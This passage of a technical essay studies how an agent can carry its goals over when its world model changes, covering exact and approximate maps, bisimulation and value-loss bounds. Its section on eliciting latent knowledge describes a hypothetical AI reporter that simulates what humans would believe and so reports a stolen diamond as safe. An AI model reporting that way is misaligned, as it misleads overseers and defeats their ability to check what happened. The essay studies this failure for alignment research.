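A search that starts from the observations instead of the reward would find the coin map at once, because what the robot sees depends on its square, its square depends on the previous square, and neither depends on the coin. But this shortcut can only drop variables. It could not replace the movements of a gas's atoms with their average energy, and Ravindran and Barto warn that searching more general maps leads to a combinatorial explosion.

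Refinement is also sensitive to small differences between states. If the robot's wheels slipped once in a million steps because the coin showed heads, the procedure would separate all eight new states from each other and from the old ones. Models learned from data contain many small errors of this kind. Wolfe and Barto ran a version of refinement on samples from a noisy ten-bit counter in which only the third and fourth bits mattered. The correct model has 16 states, and 99 of 100 runs found it, but in the other run the model grew to 80 states. They explain that one needless distinction can lead to others. If the program includes bit 10 by mistake, it must also predict bit 10, which requires bit 9, then bit 8, and so on.

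### Exact maps require equal predictions

Under an exact ordinary map φ, the two models assign the same probability to any sequence of observations the agent could make. Let P₁(ω₁…ωₙ | y) be the probability that an agent that starts in new state y and follows some course of action observes ω₁, then ω₂, and so on up to ωₙ. Let P₀ be the same probability in the old model. Then P₁(ω₁…ωₙ | y) = P₀(ω₁…ωₙ | φ(y)).

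The proof adds one observation at a time. With a as the agent's first action,

P₁(ω₁…ωₙ | y) = Σ T₁ᵃ(y′ | y) A₁(ω₁ | y′) P₁(ω₂…ωₙ | y′), summed over all new states y′.

Suppose the claim holds for sequences of n − 1 observations, so that the last factor equals P₀(ω₂…ωₙ | φ(y′)). (For n = 1, that factor is 1.) The middle factor equals A₀(ω₁ | φ(y′)) by the observation condition. Both factors now depend on y′ only through φ(y′). For each old state x, we can therefore add up the T₁ᵃ terms of all the y′ that map to x, and by the transition condition the sum is T₀ᵃ(x | φ(y)). The whole expression is then the old model's formula for P₀(ω₁…ωₙ | φ(y)). The argument also works if the agent chooses later actions in response to what it has seen. Rosas and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

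An agent that changed models because the old one predicted wrongly therefore can't have an exact ordinary map on all states. Such a map φ would turn any belief about the new states into a belief about old states that predicts the same observations, so the old model could have accounted for those observations too. A robot that was only mistaken about which square it was on would also predict wrongly, but it could correct that belief without a new model. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent adopts quantum physics because it predicts better, which is enough to rule out an exact ordinary map back to its classical model.

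The same argument applies to plans. Under an exact ordinary map, every plan has the same expected utility in the new model, scored by U∘φ, as in the old model, scored by U, so the agent could have kept planning with the old model and done equally well. An exact map therefore exists mainly when changing models doesn't affect what the agent should do.

There are exceptions if the definition of a map is broader. The robot with crossed wires predicted wrongly but still has an exact map, because relabelling corrects the commands. New sensors give another exception. Suppose an engineer adds a camera that can see the coin. The definition used by Rosas and colleagues allows a map to translate observations as well as states and actions. If the map ignores the camera's readings, the four-square model remains an exact image of the eight-state one. The old model was not wrong about the coin, because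 it made no predictions about it.

### The loophole for stochastic maps

If φ is stochastic, the exactness conditions guarantee less. For a belief b over new states and an action a, they give

A₁T₁ᵃb = A₀φT₁ᵃb = A₀T₀ᵃφb,

so the two models agree about what the agent will observe after one action, and by repetition after any fixed series of actions. But this concerns each moment taken singly, and the models may disagree about how one observation relates to the next.

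Suppose an agent watches a coin and believes that someone tossed it once, before the start. Its old model has two states, heads and tails, and the state never changes. The agent then sees heads followed by tails, which is impossible under the old model, so it adopts a new model in which someone tosses the coin again before every look. This model needs only one state, which shows heads half the time. Let φ map that state to old heads and old tails with probability ½ each. The transition condition holds because the state never changes in either model. The observation condition holds because the new state and the mixture of old states it maps to both give heads a probability of ½. So φ is exact, even though the agent's observations had refuted the old model. Both models give even odds for any single look, but they differ over two looks in a row. The new model gives each of the four possible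 sequences a probability of ¼, while the old one gives ½ to two heads, ½ to two tails and 0 to the mixed sequences.

*Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Castro, Panangaden and Precup, describes a similar gap between two definitions of bisimulation for beliefs. In its example, the agent starts in one of two states. From either one, it sees ω₁ or ω₂ with equal chance, and then ω₃ or ω₄ with equal chance. From one start, ω₃ always follows ω₁, and from the other it always follows ω₂. The weaker definition compares the next observation and the next belief separately, so the two starts are equivalent under it. They are not equivalent under the stronger definition, which also tracks which belief follows which observation.

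One can close the loophole by requiring φ to send each new state only to old states with the same observation probabilities. The two models then agree about whole sequences again. If each new state produces a single observation with certainty, as in the corridor, any exact map meets this requirement.

Stochastic maps can also be exact for a harmless reason. If the robot's old model had included the tossed coin and its new model left it out, no ordinary map would be exact, because it would have to assign each square either heads or tails, and the next toss might change the face. The stochastic map that divides each square evenly between heads and tails would be exact, and the models would agree about everything the robot can see.

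### Exact on part of the world

The result about predictions applies to maps that are exact on all states. Other maps may still be exact on a region, which may be where the agent spends most of its time. Ravindran and Barto use such partial maps for a building with five similar rooms off a corridor, where an agent must collect an object from each room. No useful exact map exists for the whole building, but each room maps exactly to the same model room, so the agent can learn a single skill for fetching an object and leaving.

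The five-square corridor has two such regions. From the left, new squares 1, 2 and 3 map to old squares 1, 2 and 3, and the conditions hold for every step the robot takes from square 1 or 2. From the right, new squares 5, 4 and 3 map to old squares 4, 3 and 2, and the conditions hold for every step from square 5 or 4. The two partial maps differ only on the middle square, which the first maps to old square 3 and the second to old square 2. De Blanc's program divided the middle square almost evenly between those two old squares.

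The old model predicts correctly as long as the robot acts only within one of these regions. The region on the right also contains the goal, so a robot near that end could use the partial map to recognise the goal without settling what the middle of the corridor corresponds to in the old model. However, a partial map gives no utility to states outside its region. A designer can map them all to one extra state that has no old counterpart, but then has to choose a utility for it. If that utility is high, the agent will try to leave the region, and if it is low, the agent will avoid leaving even when that would do no harm.

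## If there is a map, is it the only one?

The corridor's two partial maps differ on the middle square. Two ordinary maps that are exact on all states can also differ, but only if the old model contains states that no experiment can tell apart.

### The uniqueness theorem

A model is *reduced* if, for any two different states, some course of action makes some sequence of observations more likely from one than from the other. The sequence may begin with what the agent sees before it acts. The theorem is that there is at most one exact ordinary map from a given new model into a reduced old one.

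Suppose φ and ψ are both exact, and take any new state y. As the previous section proved, each sequence of observations has the same probability from y as from φ(y) under every course of action. The same is true of y and ψ(y), so no experiment can distinguish φ(y) from ψ(y). In a reduced model, that makes them the same state. This holds for every y, so φ and ψ are the same map.

The four-square corridor is reduced, since a step left distinguishes square 2 from square 3. So the map that ignores the hidden coin is the only exact ordinary map from the eight-state model to the corridor. This uniqueness doesn't require the new model to be reduced, and the eight-state model isn't, because no sensor distinguishes heads from tails.

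Rutten (2000) proves a version of the theorem for a very general class of systems, along with its converse, that if two distinct old states s and t are bisimilar, some new model has two exact maps into the old one. The states of this new model are pairs of bisimilar old states, and both members of a pair respond to each action together. Mapping each pair to its first member is exact, and so is mapping each pair to its second member, but the two maps disagree about the pair (s, t).

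The theorem doesn't extend to stochastic maps. Suppose an agent's old model allows for a two-headed coin, a fair coin and a two-tailed coin, and its new model contains only a fair coin. Mapping the new fair coin to the old one is exact. Mapping it to the two trick coins with probability ½ each is also exact, because of the loophole described in the previous section. If the agent wants to hold a fair coin, it has succeeded under the first map and failed under the second.

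### Six squares that look alike

Suppose the robot is now on a ring of six squares. It can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and it sees the same thing on every square. The old model numbers the squares 1 to 6, and the goal is to stand on square 1. The new model has the same ring but labels the squares a to f. Adding further detail to the new model, such as the hidden coin, would not change the argument.

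Every rotation of the ring is an automorphism, a rearrangement that leaves all transitions and observations unchanged. An exact map has to send each clockwise step to a clockwise step, so the old square it assigns to new square *a* determines where it sends the others. There are therefore six exact ordinary maps, and each makes a different new square the goal. De Blanc's objective is zero for all six.

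Averaging over the six maps gives every new square a utility of 1/6. Every plan then has the same expected utility, so the robot has no reason to go anywhere.

Breaking the tie by name, for example by matching a with 1, would violate de Blanc's requirement that labels not matter. That requirement conflicts with the requirement that isomorphic models get an isomorphism. Suppose a procedure ignores labels and returns a single map φ. Renumbering the old squares one step clockwise leaves the old model's tables unchanged, so the procedure must return the same φ. But because the procedure ignores labels, φ must also shift by one step. Both can be true only if φ gives every old square the same probability, 1/6, and that map is not an isomorphism. It also fits very poorly, at about 43 nats when φ⁻¹ is uniform too. De Blanc's program would instead settle on one of the six rotations, depending on its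 random starting values.

Averaging preserves more of the utility function when the ring is less symmetric. If squares 1 and 4 each have a lamp, the only remaining symmetry is the half turn. Averaging over the two remaining maps gives each lamp square a utility of ½ and the others 0. The robot then goes to a lamp, though it may be the wrong one.

### A box that nobody opens

The ring's squares at least differ in location. Suppose instead that the robot stands next to a sealed box holding either a diamond or a pebble. A lever swaps them, and nothing the robot can sense depends on which is inside. The robot's utility is 1 if the box holds the diamond. In the new model, the two conditions are p and q. One exact map sends p to "diamond" and q to "pebble", and the other does the reverse. The robot should pull the lever in q under the first map, but in p under the second.

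If the lever breaks, so that the contents never change, two more maps become exact. One sends both p and q to "diamond", so the robot's goal counts as met whatever happens, and the other sends both to "pebble".

Merging bisimilar states can restore uniqueness. Rutten shows that it turns any system into a reduced one. But a merged state that covers both the diamond and the pebble has no single utility, so merging works only for goals that don't depend on undetectable differences. Many human goals do depend on them. Someone who wants a diamond kept safe does not want it replaced by a perfect fake, even if nobody would ever notice.

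### What the agent remembers

Experiments give an agent only future observations, but its memories may also help it choose between maps. If neither model involves chance, matching one new state to an old one also determines the match for every state the robot can reach from it, because the transition condition extends the match at each step. If the ring robot knows that it started on old square 1, and its new model places that start on c, then c must match 1, which leaves only one of the six rotations. Similarly, a robot that saw the diamond go into the box and has counted the pulls of the lever knows which condition is which.

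This is the most principled of the tie-breakers, since it relies on something the two models share. It needs an extra input, because the robot's starting point isn't in the transition or observation matrices. It also stops working when chance is involved. For example, if a hidden coin is tossed at every step to decide whether the diamond or the pebble is in the box, remembering the first toss doesn't help predict the second.

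### Ties in the corridor

The theorem says nothing about imperfect maps, and an agent whose old model predicted badly will usually have no other kind. There are 1,024 ordinary maps from the five-square corridor to the four-square one. Count one error for each transition that a map breaks and one for each square where it gets the observation wrong. No map has fewer than two errors, and these four have exactly two:

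| Old squares for new squares 1 to 5 | Broken transitions | Wrong observations | New squares that count as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | right from 2, left from 3 | none | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | right from 3, left from 4 | none | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | left from 5 | at 4 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | right from 1 | at 2 | 5 |

Under the map 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, the robot can achieve its goal by stopping one step short of the right wall, but under 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 it has to reach the wall. If a wrong observation counts as much as w broken transitions, the first map has a total error of 1 + w and the second has a total error of 2. The robot's goal therefore depends on whether w is above or below 1, and nothing in either model sets w.

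De Blanc's objective implicitly sets how to weigh the errors. It assigns an infinite penalty to any map that sends new square 4 to the old right end, because such a map rules out what the robot sees there. The penalty for the map 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 stays finite if φ⁻¹ is suitably spread. It is reasonable to treat observations as more reliable than theories about how squares connect, but someone who cared about the distance from the left wall might weigh the errors the other way.

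Memory makes the problem worse. A robot that matches squares step by step gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 if it starts at the left end and 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 if it starts at the right end. Two identical robots would end up with different goals because they entered the same corridor from different ends.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

So far the only evidence for a map has been the structure of the two models. One could also learn a map from examples, by having people say what some of the new states correspond to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how this can go wrong.

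In the paper's example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts the video that will follow. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. The predictor's model corresponds to the new world model, the human model corresponds to the old one, and the reporter contains the map.

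The intended reporter is a *direct translator*, which computes each human concept from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond. The feared alternative is a *human simulator*, which uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, but differ if, for example, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The training data either contain no such cases or label them wrongly, and wrong labels favour the human simulator.

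A structural test like de Blanc's might not pick out the right map. Suppose the human model predicts that a complicated plan leaves the diamond alone, while the predictor correctly predicts that the plan replaces it with a fake. The direct translator fails the transition condition, because acting and then translating gives "gone", while translating and then acting gives "there". The human simulator gives "there" in both orders and also matches the video. The human simulator therefore fits better, but it is the wrong map because it reproduces the old model's mistake.

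Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. The person who planned the tampering could label it, or AI assistants could teach people more about the world. The most ambitious proposal is to search for the change to the human model that most improves its predictions, then have people answer questions using the improved model. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People would then face an ontological crisis of their own, and the original translation problem would remain unsolved.

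### Does simplicity help?

If two reporters fit the data equally well, training could favour the simpler one. Which one is simpler may depend on the size of the predictor. The direct translator looks simpler because it needs only a definition of each human concept, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator may grow with the predictor, as more layers of physics come between the predictor's variables and everyday objects. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it would be the simpler reporter for a large enough predictor.

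They find that penalising computation time is somewhat more promising, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, its computation may already determine what people will believe, but not whether the theft takes place. A reporter can then save time by reporting what people will believe instead of what happens. They also suggest checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many inputs. They raise an objection to this idea but don't consider it conclusive.

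The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for other solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000. The prizes went to proposals that survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, and ARC found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One proposal required the reporter's answers to change only slightly when the predictor's state changes slightly. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the state only slightly but can reverse the correct answer.

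The small examples raise the same doubts about simplicity. All six rotations of the ring are equally simple. For the box with the broken lever, the simplest maps send everything to "diamond" or everything to "pebble". In the corridor, the map 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 has a very short formula, "the smaller of n and 4". But if we numbered the squares from the right, that formula would describe the map we now write as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, so this kind of simplicity depends on the labels that de Blanc wanted to exclude.

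### From easy questions to all questions

There is also a general argument against learning a map from a limited set of easy examples. An *automated ontology identifier* is a procedure that takes a predictor and the correct answers to one yes-or-no question on a set of easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

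Repeating the procedure can extend these guarantees to more cases. Every new "yes" is certain to be right, so it can join the easy set. One then uses the larger set to train another predictor and find another reporter. If a suitable predictor exists at every stage, the process can stop only when it covers every case. A finite set of easy answers would then determine how a concept applies in situations nobody has imagined.

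The argument is that this is implausible, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would look normal, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. It is hard to see how a procedure could detect that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond" if its examples contained nothing about values. Refusing to answer strange cases doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the procedure would still have to identify which cases are strange in a way that matters.

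This argument does not prove impossibility, and it has drawn good replies. It assumes that every case has a true answer, which amounts to assuming that someone has already settled how the concept extends. If some cases are ambiguous, a reporter can flag them, and a planner can look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. The argument also assumes that a suitable predictor exists at every stage, which is a stronger assumption when the range of cases is wider. There is little reason to believe it if the range includes cases where the question has no clear meaning. The process might stop at some set of cases that follow from the easy ones.

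The dog example also looks easier to explain if the procedure has the whole human model and not just answers to one question. In that model, a healthy dog that eats stays alive. The mirrored dog eats and starves, so a map that sends it to "healthy dog" breaks the transition condition. Mirroring a diamond changes nothing that the human model predicts about it. Structure can therefore separate these two cases without information about values. It can't settle the carbon-14 case from the first section, where the old model has no rule that treats the two kinds of carbon differently.

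### Asking a person

The corridor's designer could settle the tie by saying whether square 4 is as good as square 5, since the question is about what the designer wants. But the designer would have to understand the new states well enough to compare them, which may not be possible if the agent learned its new model from experience.

Asking is less useful when the tie concerns a fact. On the ring, the designer wouldn't know which square "c" refers to, so the robot would have to stand on it and ask "Is it this one?" Even then, the designer could answer only by seeing some difference between the squares that the robot can't. With the sealed box, the designer may know no more than the robot. In the vault, a human simulator reproduces exactly the labels people give when asked whether the diamond is there. A sensible agent would therefore ask people which outcomes they prefer, among those it can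 describe to them, and use other means to establish the facts.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

ELK remains unsolved, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) explains part of the difficulty. The paper describes the world with a causal model and defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. It considers training methods that score an AI only on its behaviour and could select any AI that performs optimally in training. If the evaluator would make mistakes in any situation outside training, such a method may produce an AI that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one, even if every verdict during training is correct. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every optimal AI is dishonest.

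Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the correct translation is trivial. The ambiguity remains anyway, so solving the problem of different ontologies would not be enough to remove it. The theorem shows that something more is needed to single out the correct translation, but doesn't establish what. It doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal workings or have a well-chosen bias towards honest reporters.

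Experiments show the same kind of ambiguity in real networks. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting two versions of Llama 3.1 to separate true statements from false ones with no labels, or with labels only for easy statements. Some of the methods look for a direction in the network's internal activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish truth from its exact reverse, because swapping "true" and "false" in every answer leaves the answers just as consistent. The methods also often found features other than truth. On a set of political claims, most of them picked out the claims' political leaning, though the prompt was about truth.

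They also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with opinions on political questions that have no agreed answer. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, and one marked every liberal opinion as correct. An agent with a map of this kind would get no warning that its old concepts no longer gave a definite answer. None of the methods was reliable on all the tests, though the tests didn't cover every existing approach.

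The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved from comparing reporters to explaining networks. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using how a network arrives at its prediction to distinguish a diamond that stays from one that only appears to stay. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. By June 2026, the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* was to follow a network during training and record structure as it appears. This resembles using shared history as a tie-breaker, since it may be easier to say what a concept refers to if one saw it form.

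In *Returning to ARC*, a post from summer 2026, ARC's returning executive director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of networks very probably exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical.

Others still hope to get the right reporter through training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes the problem as a choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, as the 2021 report did. It trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and asks it to answer as if for an ideal one. This encourages the model to represent the difference between what is true and what a weak evaluator believes. But the training included no ideal evaluator, so the model has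 to extrapolate, and more than one extrapolation fits the evaluators it has seen.

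## What does an approximate map still guarantee?

An agent that changed models because the old one predicted badly will usually have only an approximate map. The map may give a new state the wrong utility or match it to an old state with a different future. Errors in utility matter more directly to an agent that plans with its new model.

### Errors in value

Let W be the utility function the designer would write for the new model if they understood every new state. Suppose the translated utility is within ε of W on every state. A plan's expected utility is an average over states, so it is also off by at most ε.

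If plan A leads plan B by more than 2ε under the translated utility, the ranking is correct. At worst, the translated utility is ε too high for A and ε too low for B, which still leaves A ahead.

If the gap is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, but it can't lose much. Write u for a plan's translated expected utility and w for its right one. If the agent picks A although B is really best, then u(A) ≥ u(B), and

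w(B) − w(A) ≤ (u(B) + ε) − (u(A) − ε) ≤ 2ε.

The loss can reach this limit. With ε = 0.1, plans worth 0.4 and 0.6 could both get a translated utility of 0.5, and an agent that chose the worse plan would lose 0.2.

This gives some reason to prefer de Blanc's stochastic map of the corridor. Under the graded goal, the rival ordinary maps give the middle square a value of either 1 or 2. If the right value lies between these, either map could be off by as much as 1, while the stochastic map's 1.495 is off by at most 0.505.

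Many agents collect utility at every step instead of once at the end. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes utility t steps away count γᵗ times as much as utility now. If the largest utility per step is U_max, the largest possible total is U_max/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and U_max = 1. An error of ε at every step adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so the plan that looks best is worse than the actual best plan by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the same example, with ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10.

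The difficulty is that nobody has W, so nobody can measure ε. A designer can check the translated utility only on states they understand.

### Should the best decision stay the best?

One informal criterion for a good change of ontology is that the best decision before the change should still be the best after it. New concepts should extend the old ones without overturning them, as relativity leaves classical mechanics intact at moderate speeds. For example, a statistician who adds a variable to a regression model still wants the smallest sum of squared errors, so the old goal favours the new model if it reduces that sum. The proposal uses a best-fitting map like de Blanc's to compare ontologies, but it does not make the criterion precise.

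Under the 2ε bound, the best decision stays the best if it leads every other by more than 2ε. If its lead is smaller, another decision may replace it, but the replacement is at most 2ε worse. Requiring the best decision to stay the same is therefore stricter than necessary for near-ties. This criterion also ignores how the other decisions rank, which matters if the best one becomes unavailable.

A more serious problem is that a better model ought to change some decisions. A robot that learns its corridor has five squares should take four steps to the far end instead of three. If an agent accepted only models that changed none of its decisions, it would reject the most useful ones. Requiring decisions to stay the same is reasonable in situations that the old model already predicted well, where a changed decision would suggest that the goal had changed.

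### Errors in dynamics

The other kind of error is a failure of the transition condition, where acting then translating gives a different distribution from translating then acting. Let δ be the largest *total variation* distance between the two distributions. This distance is the biggest difference in the probability they give to any one event. An exact map has δ = 0.

De Blanc's agent forecasts with its new model, so δ doesn't affect its forecasts. δ matters if a designer tested a plan in the old model and wants to know whether the result still holds, or if the agent keeps using old plans to save computation. It also matters if U partly reflected what a state was likely to lead to. For example, someone who valued a key because it opened a door has to revise that value if the door is welded shut in the new model.

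To see how the errors accumulate, suppose φ is an ordinary map and a plan chooses each action using only the old counterpart of the current state. Let V₁(y) be the plan's discounted total utility from new state y, scored by U∘φ, and let V₀(x) be its discounted total utility from old state x, scored by U. Let D be the largest difference between V₁(y) and V₀(φ(y)) over all new states y.

The utility at the current step is the same in both models, since the new state gets its counterpart's utility. Any difference comes from the next step onwards, which the discount multiplies by γ. Replacing the next new state's value with its counterpart's value changes the total by at most D. What remains is the average of V₀ under two distributions that differ by at most δ. Since V₀ lies between 0 and U_max/(1 − γ), these averages differ by at most δU_max/(1 − γ). Therefore

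D ≤ γ(D + δU_max/(1 − γ)), and so D ≤ γδU_max/(1 − γ)².

Researchers call this kind of result a *simulation lemma*. Its bound for transition errors contains the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the bound for utility errors contains only the first power. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that errors in reward are mild compared with errors in the model. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in every utility gives a bound of 0.1 out of 10, while the same error in every transition gives a bound of 0.9.

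The bound overstates large errors because it lets the models misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step, even after they have misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the probability that the two forecasts still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For U_max = 1, this gives

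D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Lobel and Parr prove this for two models with the same states, but the argument also works across an ordinary map. The table compares the two bounds.

| γ | δ | Largest possible total | Simple bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 | 6.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |

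No bound that uses only γ and δ can be tighter, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this one. In one model, the agent stays forever in a state worth 1. In the other, it slips with probability δ at each step into a state worth 0 and never gets out. An error of one in a hundred is serious here because it always moves the agent toward the worse state, and nothing moves it back. The last row of the table shows that, for a patient agent, the resulting error in value can be half of the most it could achieve.

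Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that carries out a wrong model's best plan in the right model loses at most twice the error in value. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 6.2 out of 10.

In many models, the error is much smaller than the worst case. The corridor map that sends new squares 1 to 5 to old squares 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 gets two transitions completely wrong, so δ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the simple bound is 90 and the sharper one is 9, out of a possible 10. But if the plan is to always step right, and each step spent at the right end has a utility of 1, the plan's values in the two models differ by at most 0.81. That largest difference occurs when the robot starts on new square 2, where it needs three steps to reach the end and the old model predicts two. The plan is also the best one in both models, so using it loses nothing. The wrong transition only delays the robot by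 a step here, but δ would also be 1 if it trapped the robot.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

A *bisimulation metric* measures how different two states are in their present utility and their prospects. The original version compares states of one model. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to two models with the same actions. If U₁ is the new model's utility function, the distance between new state y and old state x is

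d(y, x) = |U₁(y) − U(x)| + γ maxₐ W_d(T₁ᵃ(· | y), T₀ᵃ(· | x)).

W_d is the *Wasserstein distance*, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from y′ to x′ is d(y′, x′). Misplaced probability therefore adds little to W_d if it lands on a state with similar prospects. The definition of d is circular, but one can compute d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and reapplying the definition until the values converge.

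Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable totals from y and x differ by at most d(y, x). They also show that if the two models share a state space and have equal utilities, the distance between a state in one model and the same state in the other is at most the simple bound, γδU_max/(1 − γ)². The metric's guarantee can be much tighter than that bound.

*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) allows the models to have different actions as well. In it, an agent finds the best plan in one model and uses it in another by mapping the second model's states back to the first, the same direction as φ. With a suitable matching of actions, the agent loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a state and its counterpart. The bound is smallest when each state is mapped to the nearest state in the first model, so the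 metric can also be used to choose the map.

In the corridor, with U₁ = U∘φ and the same map as before, the largest distance is 4.26, between new square 2 and old square 2. That is less than 9 but well above the actual disagreement of 0.81, because the metric takes a maximum over actions and so covers every course of action, including those no sensible robot would take. For example, a robot could take two steps right and then move left and right forever. The old model predicts that it would be on the goal square at every second step, while the new model predicts that it would never be there. The bound on the loss is then 20 × 4.26, or about 85, which guarantees nothing on a scale of 10.

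A deeper problem is that the metric requires U₁. An agent in an ontological crisis can substitute U∘φ, as above, but then it is using the map to judge the map itself. This still detects some bad maps, such as the one that sends every new square to old square 4. The robot could walk away from that square in the old model, so the distance is 9. But suppose the old model also contained a paradise state with a utility of 1 that the robot could never leave. Sending every new square there would make all distances zero, which is a perfect score, but it would leave the agent with no reason to do anything. Only the observations could rule out this map, and the metric doesn't compare them.

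### Merging states by what they are worth

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) relaxes the exact conditions by defining an approximate homomorphism as a map that merges state–action pairs only if they have similar rewards and similar probabilities of reaching each merged state. Bounds like the simulation lemma then limit the resulting error in value.

Alternatively, we can ignore the dynamics and compare *action-values*. The action-value of a in state s is the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) proves that if merged states differ by at most ε in the value of every action, the best plan in the merged model loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in the original.

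The proof has three steps. First, the merged model's action-values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the real ones. Second, the action that looks best in the merged model is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the real best action, if the agent acts optimally from then on. Third, the agent can make such a mistake at every step, so the bound on the total loss grows by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), to 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10.

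Majeed and Hutter extend this to maps that also merge actions, with a bound twice as large, 4ε/(1 − γ)². The bound holds whatever weights the merged model assigns to the original states within each group.

A map that merges states because their *state-values* match (the total utility available from each state under optimal action) can still lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Imagine two rooms with two doors each. The prize is behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in the other. Both rooms have the same state-value, but an agent that merges them can't choose the correct door in both. A map based on action-values would keep the rooms separate, because the left door has a different value in each room, and so does the right.

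Requiring the same best action in both states doesn't fully repair this. Hutter gives an example with two states and two actions, α and β:

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always state 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | either state, with equal chance |

For an agent that cares only about its immediate reward, α is better in both states. Suppose someone merges the states and estimates each action's reward from long experience of taking only that action. Under α the agent is always in state 0 and earns 1/6 per step. Under β it spends half its time in each state and earns 1/4. β looks better, although it is worse in both states, because each estimate also reflects how rewarding the states are where the agent usually takes that action.

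The values of these two states are far apart, but Majeed and Hutter report that even when merged states have the same best action and nearly equal values, a deterministic plan from the merged model can be arbitrarily bad in the original. Merging states with the same best action is safe if their values are exactly equal. For nearly equal values, Majeed conjectures that it is safe if the merged states also share all their nearly optimal actions. Tests on randomly generated problems found no counterexample, but there is no proof.

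In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) relax the exact conditions in another way, by describing each state of the small model as a probability distribution over states of the large one. If the dynamics commute with this description under every plan, each small state's value is the corresponding average of large-state values, and optimal plans in one model correspond to optimal plans in the other. This condition is strictly weaker than an exact homomorphism. If it fails, they use the closest least-squares fit and derive an upper bound on the error and a lower bound on performance in the large model.

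Their map and the rewards both run in the direction of de Blanc's φ⁻¹, since the small model's reward is an average of rewards that the large model already has. But an agent in an ontological crisis knows the averages and needs the individual values. If an old state is worth 1 and corresponds to an even mixture of two new states, the new states might be worth 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and both pairs satisfy the theorem.

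### Which guarantees need the answer first

Most of these results therefore assume that the reward is known in both models. The table gives each result's upper bound on the loss, with U_max = 1 and utility collected at every step.

| What has to be close | Largest loss | Needs utilities on new states first? |
|---|---|---|
| Translated and right utility, within ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | Yes, to measure ε |
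| Transitions before and after translation, within δ | 2γδ/(1 − γ)² | No |
| Bisimulation distance, at most d (Tao and colleagues) | 2d/(1 − γ) | Yes |
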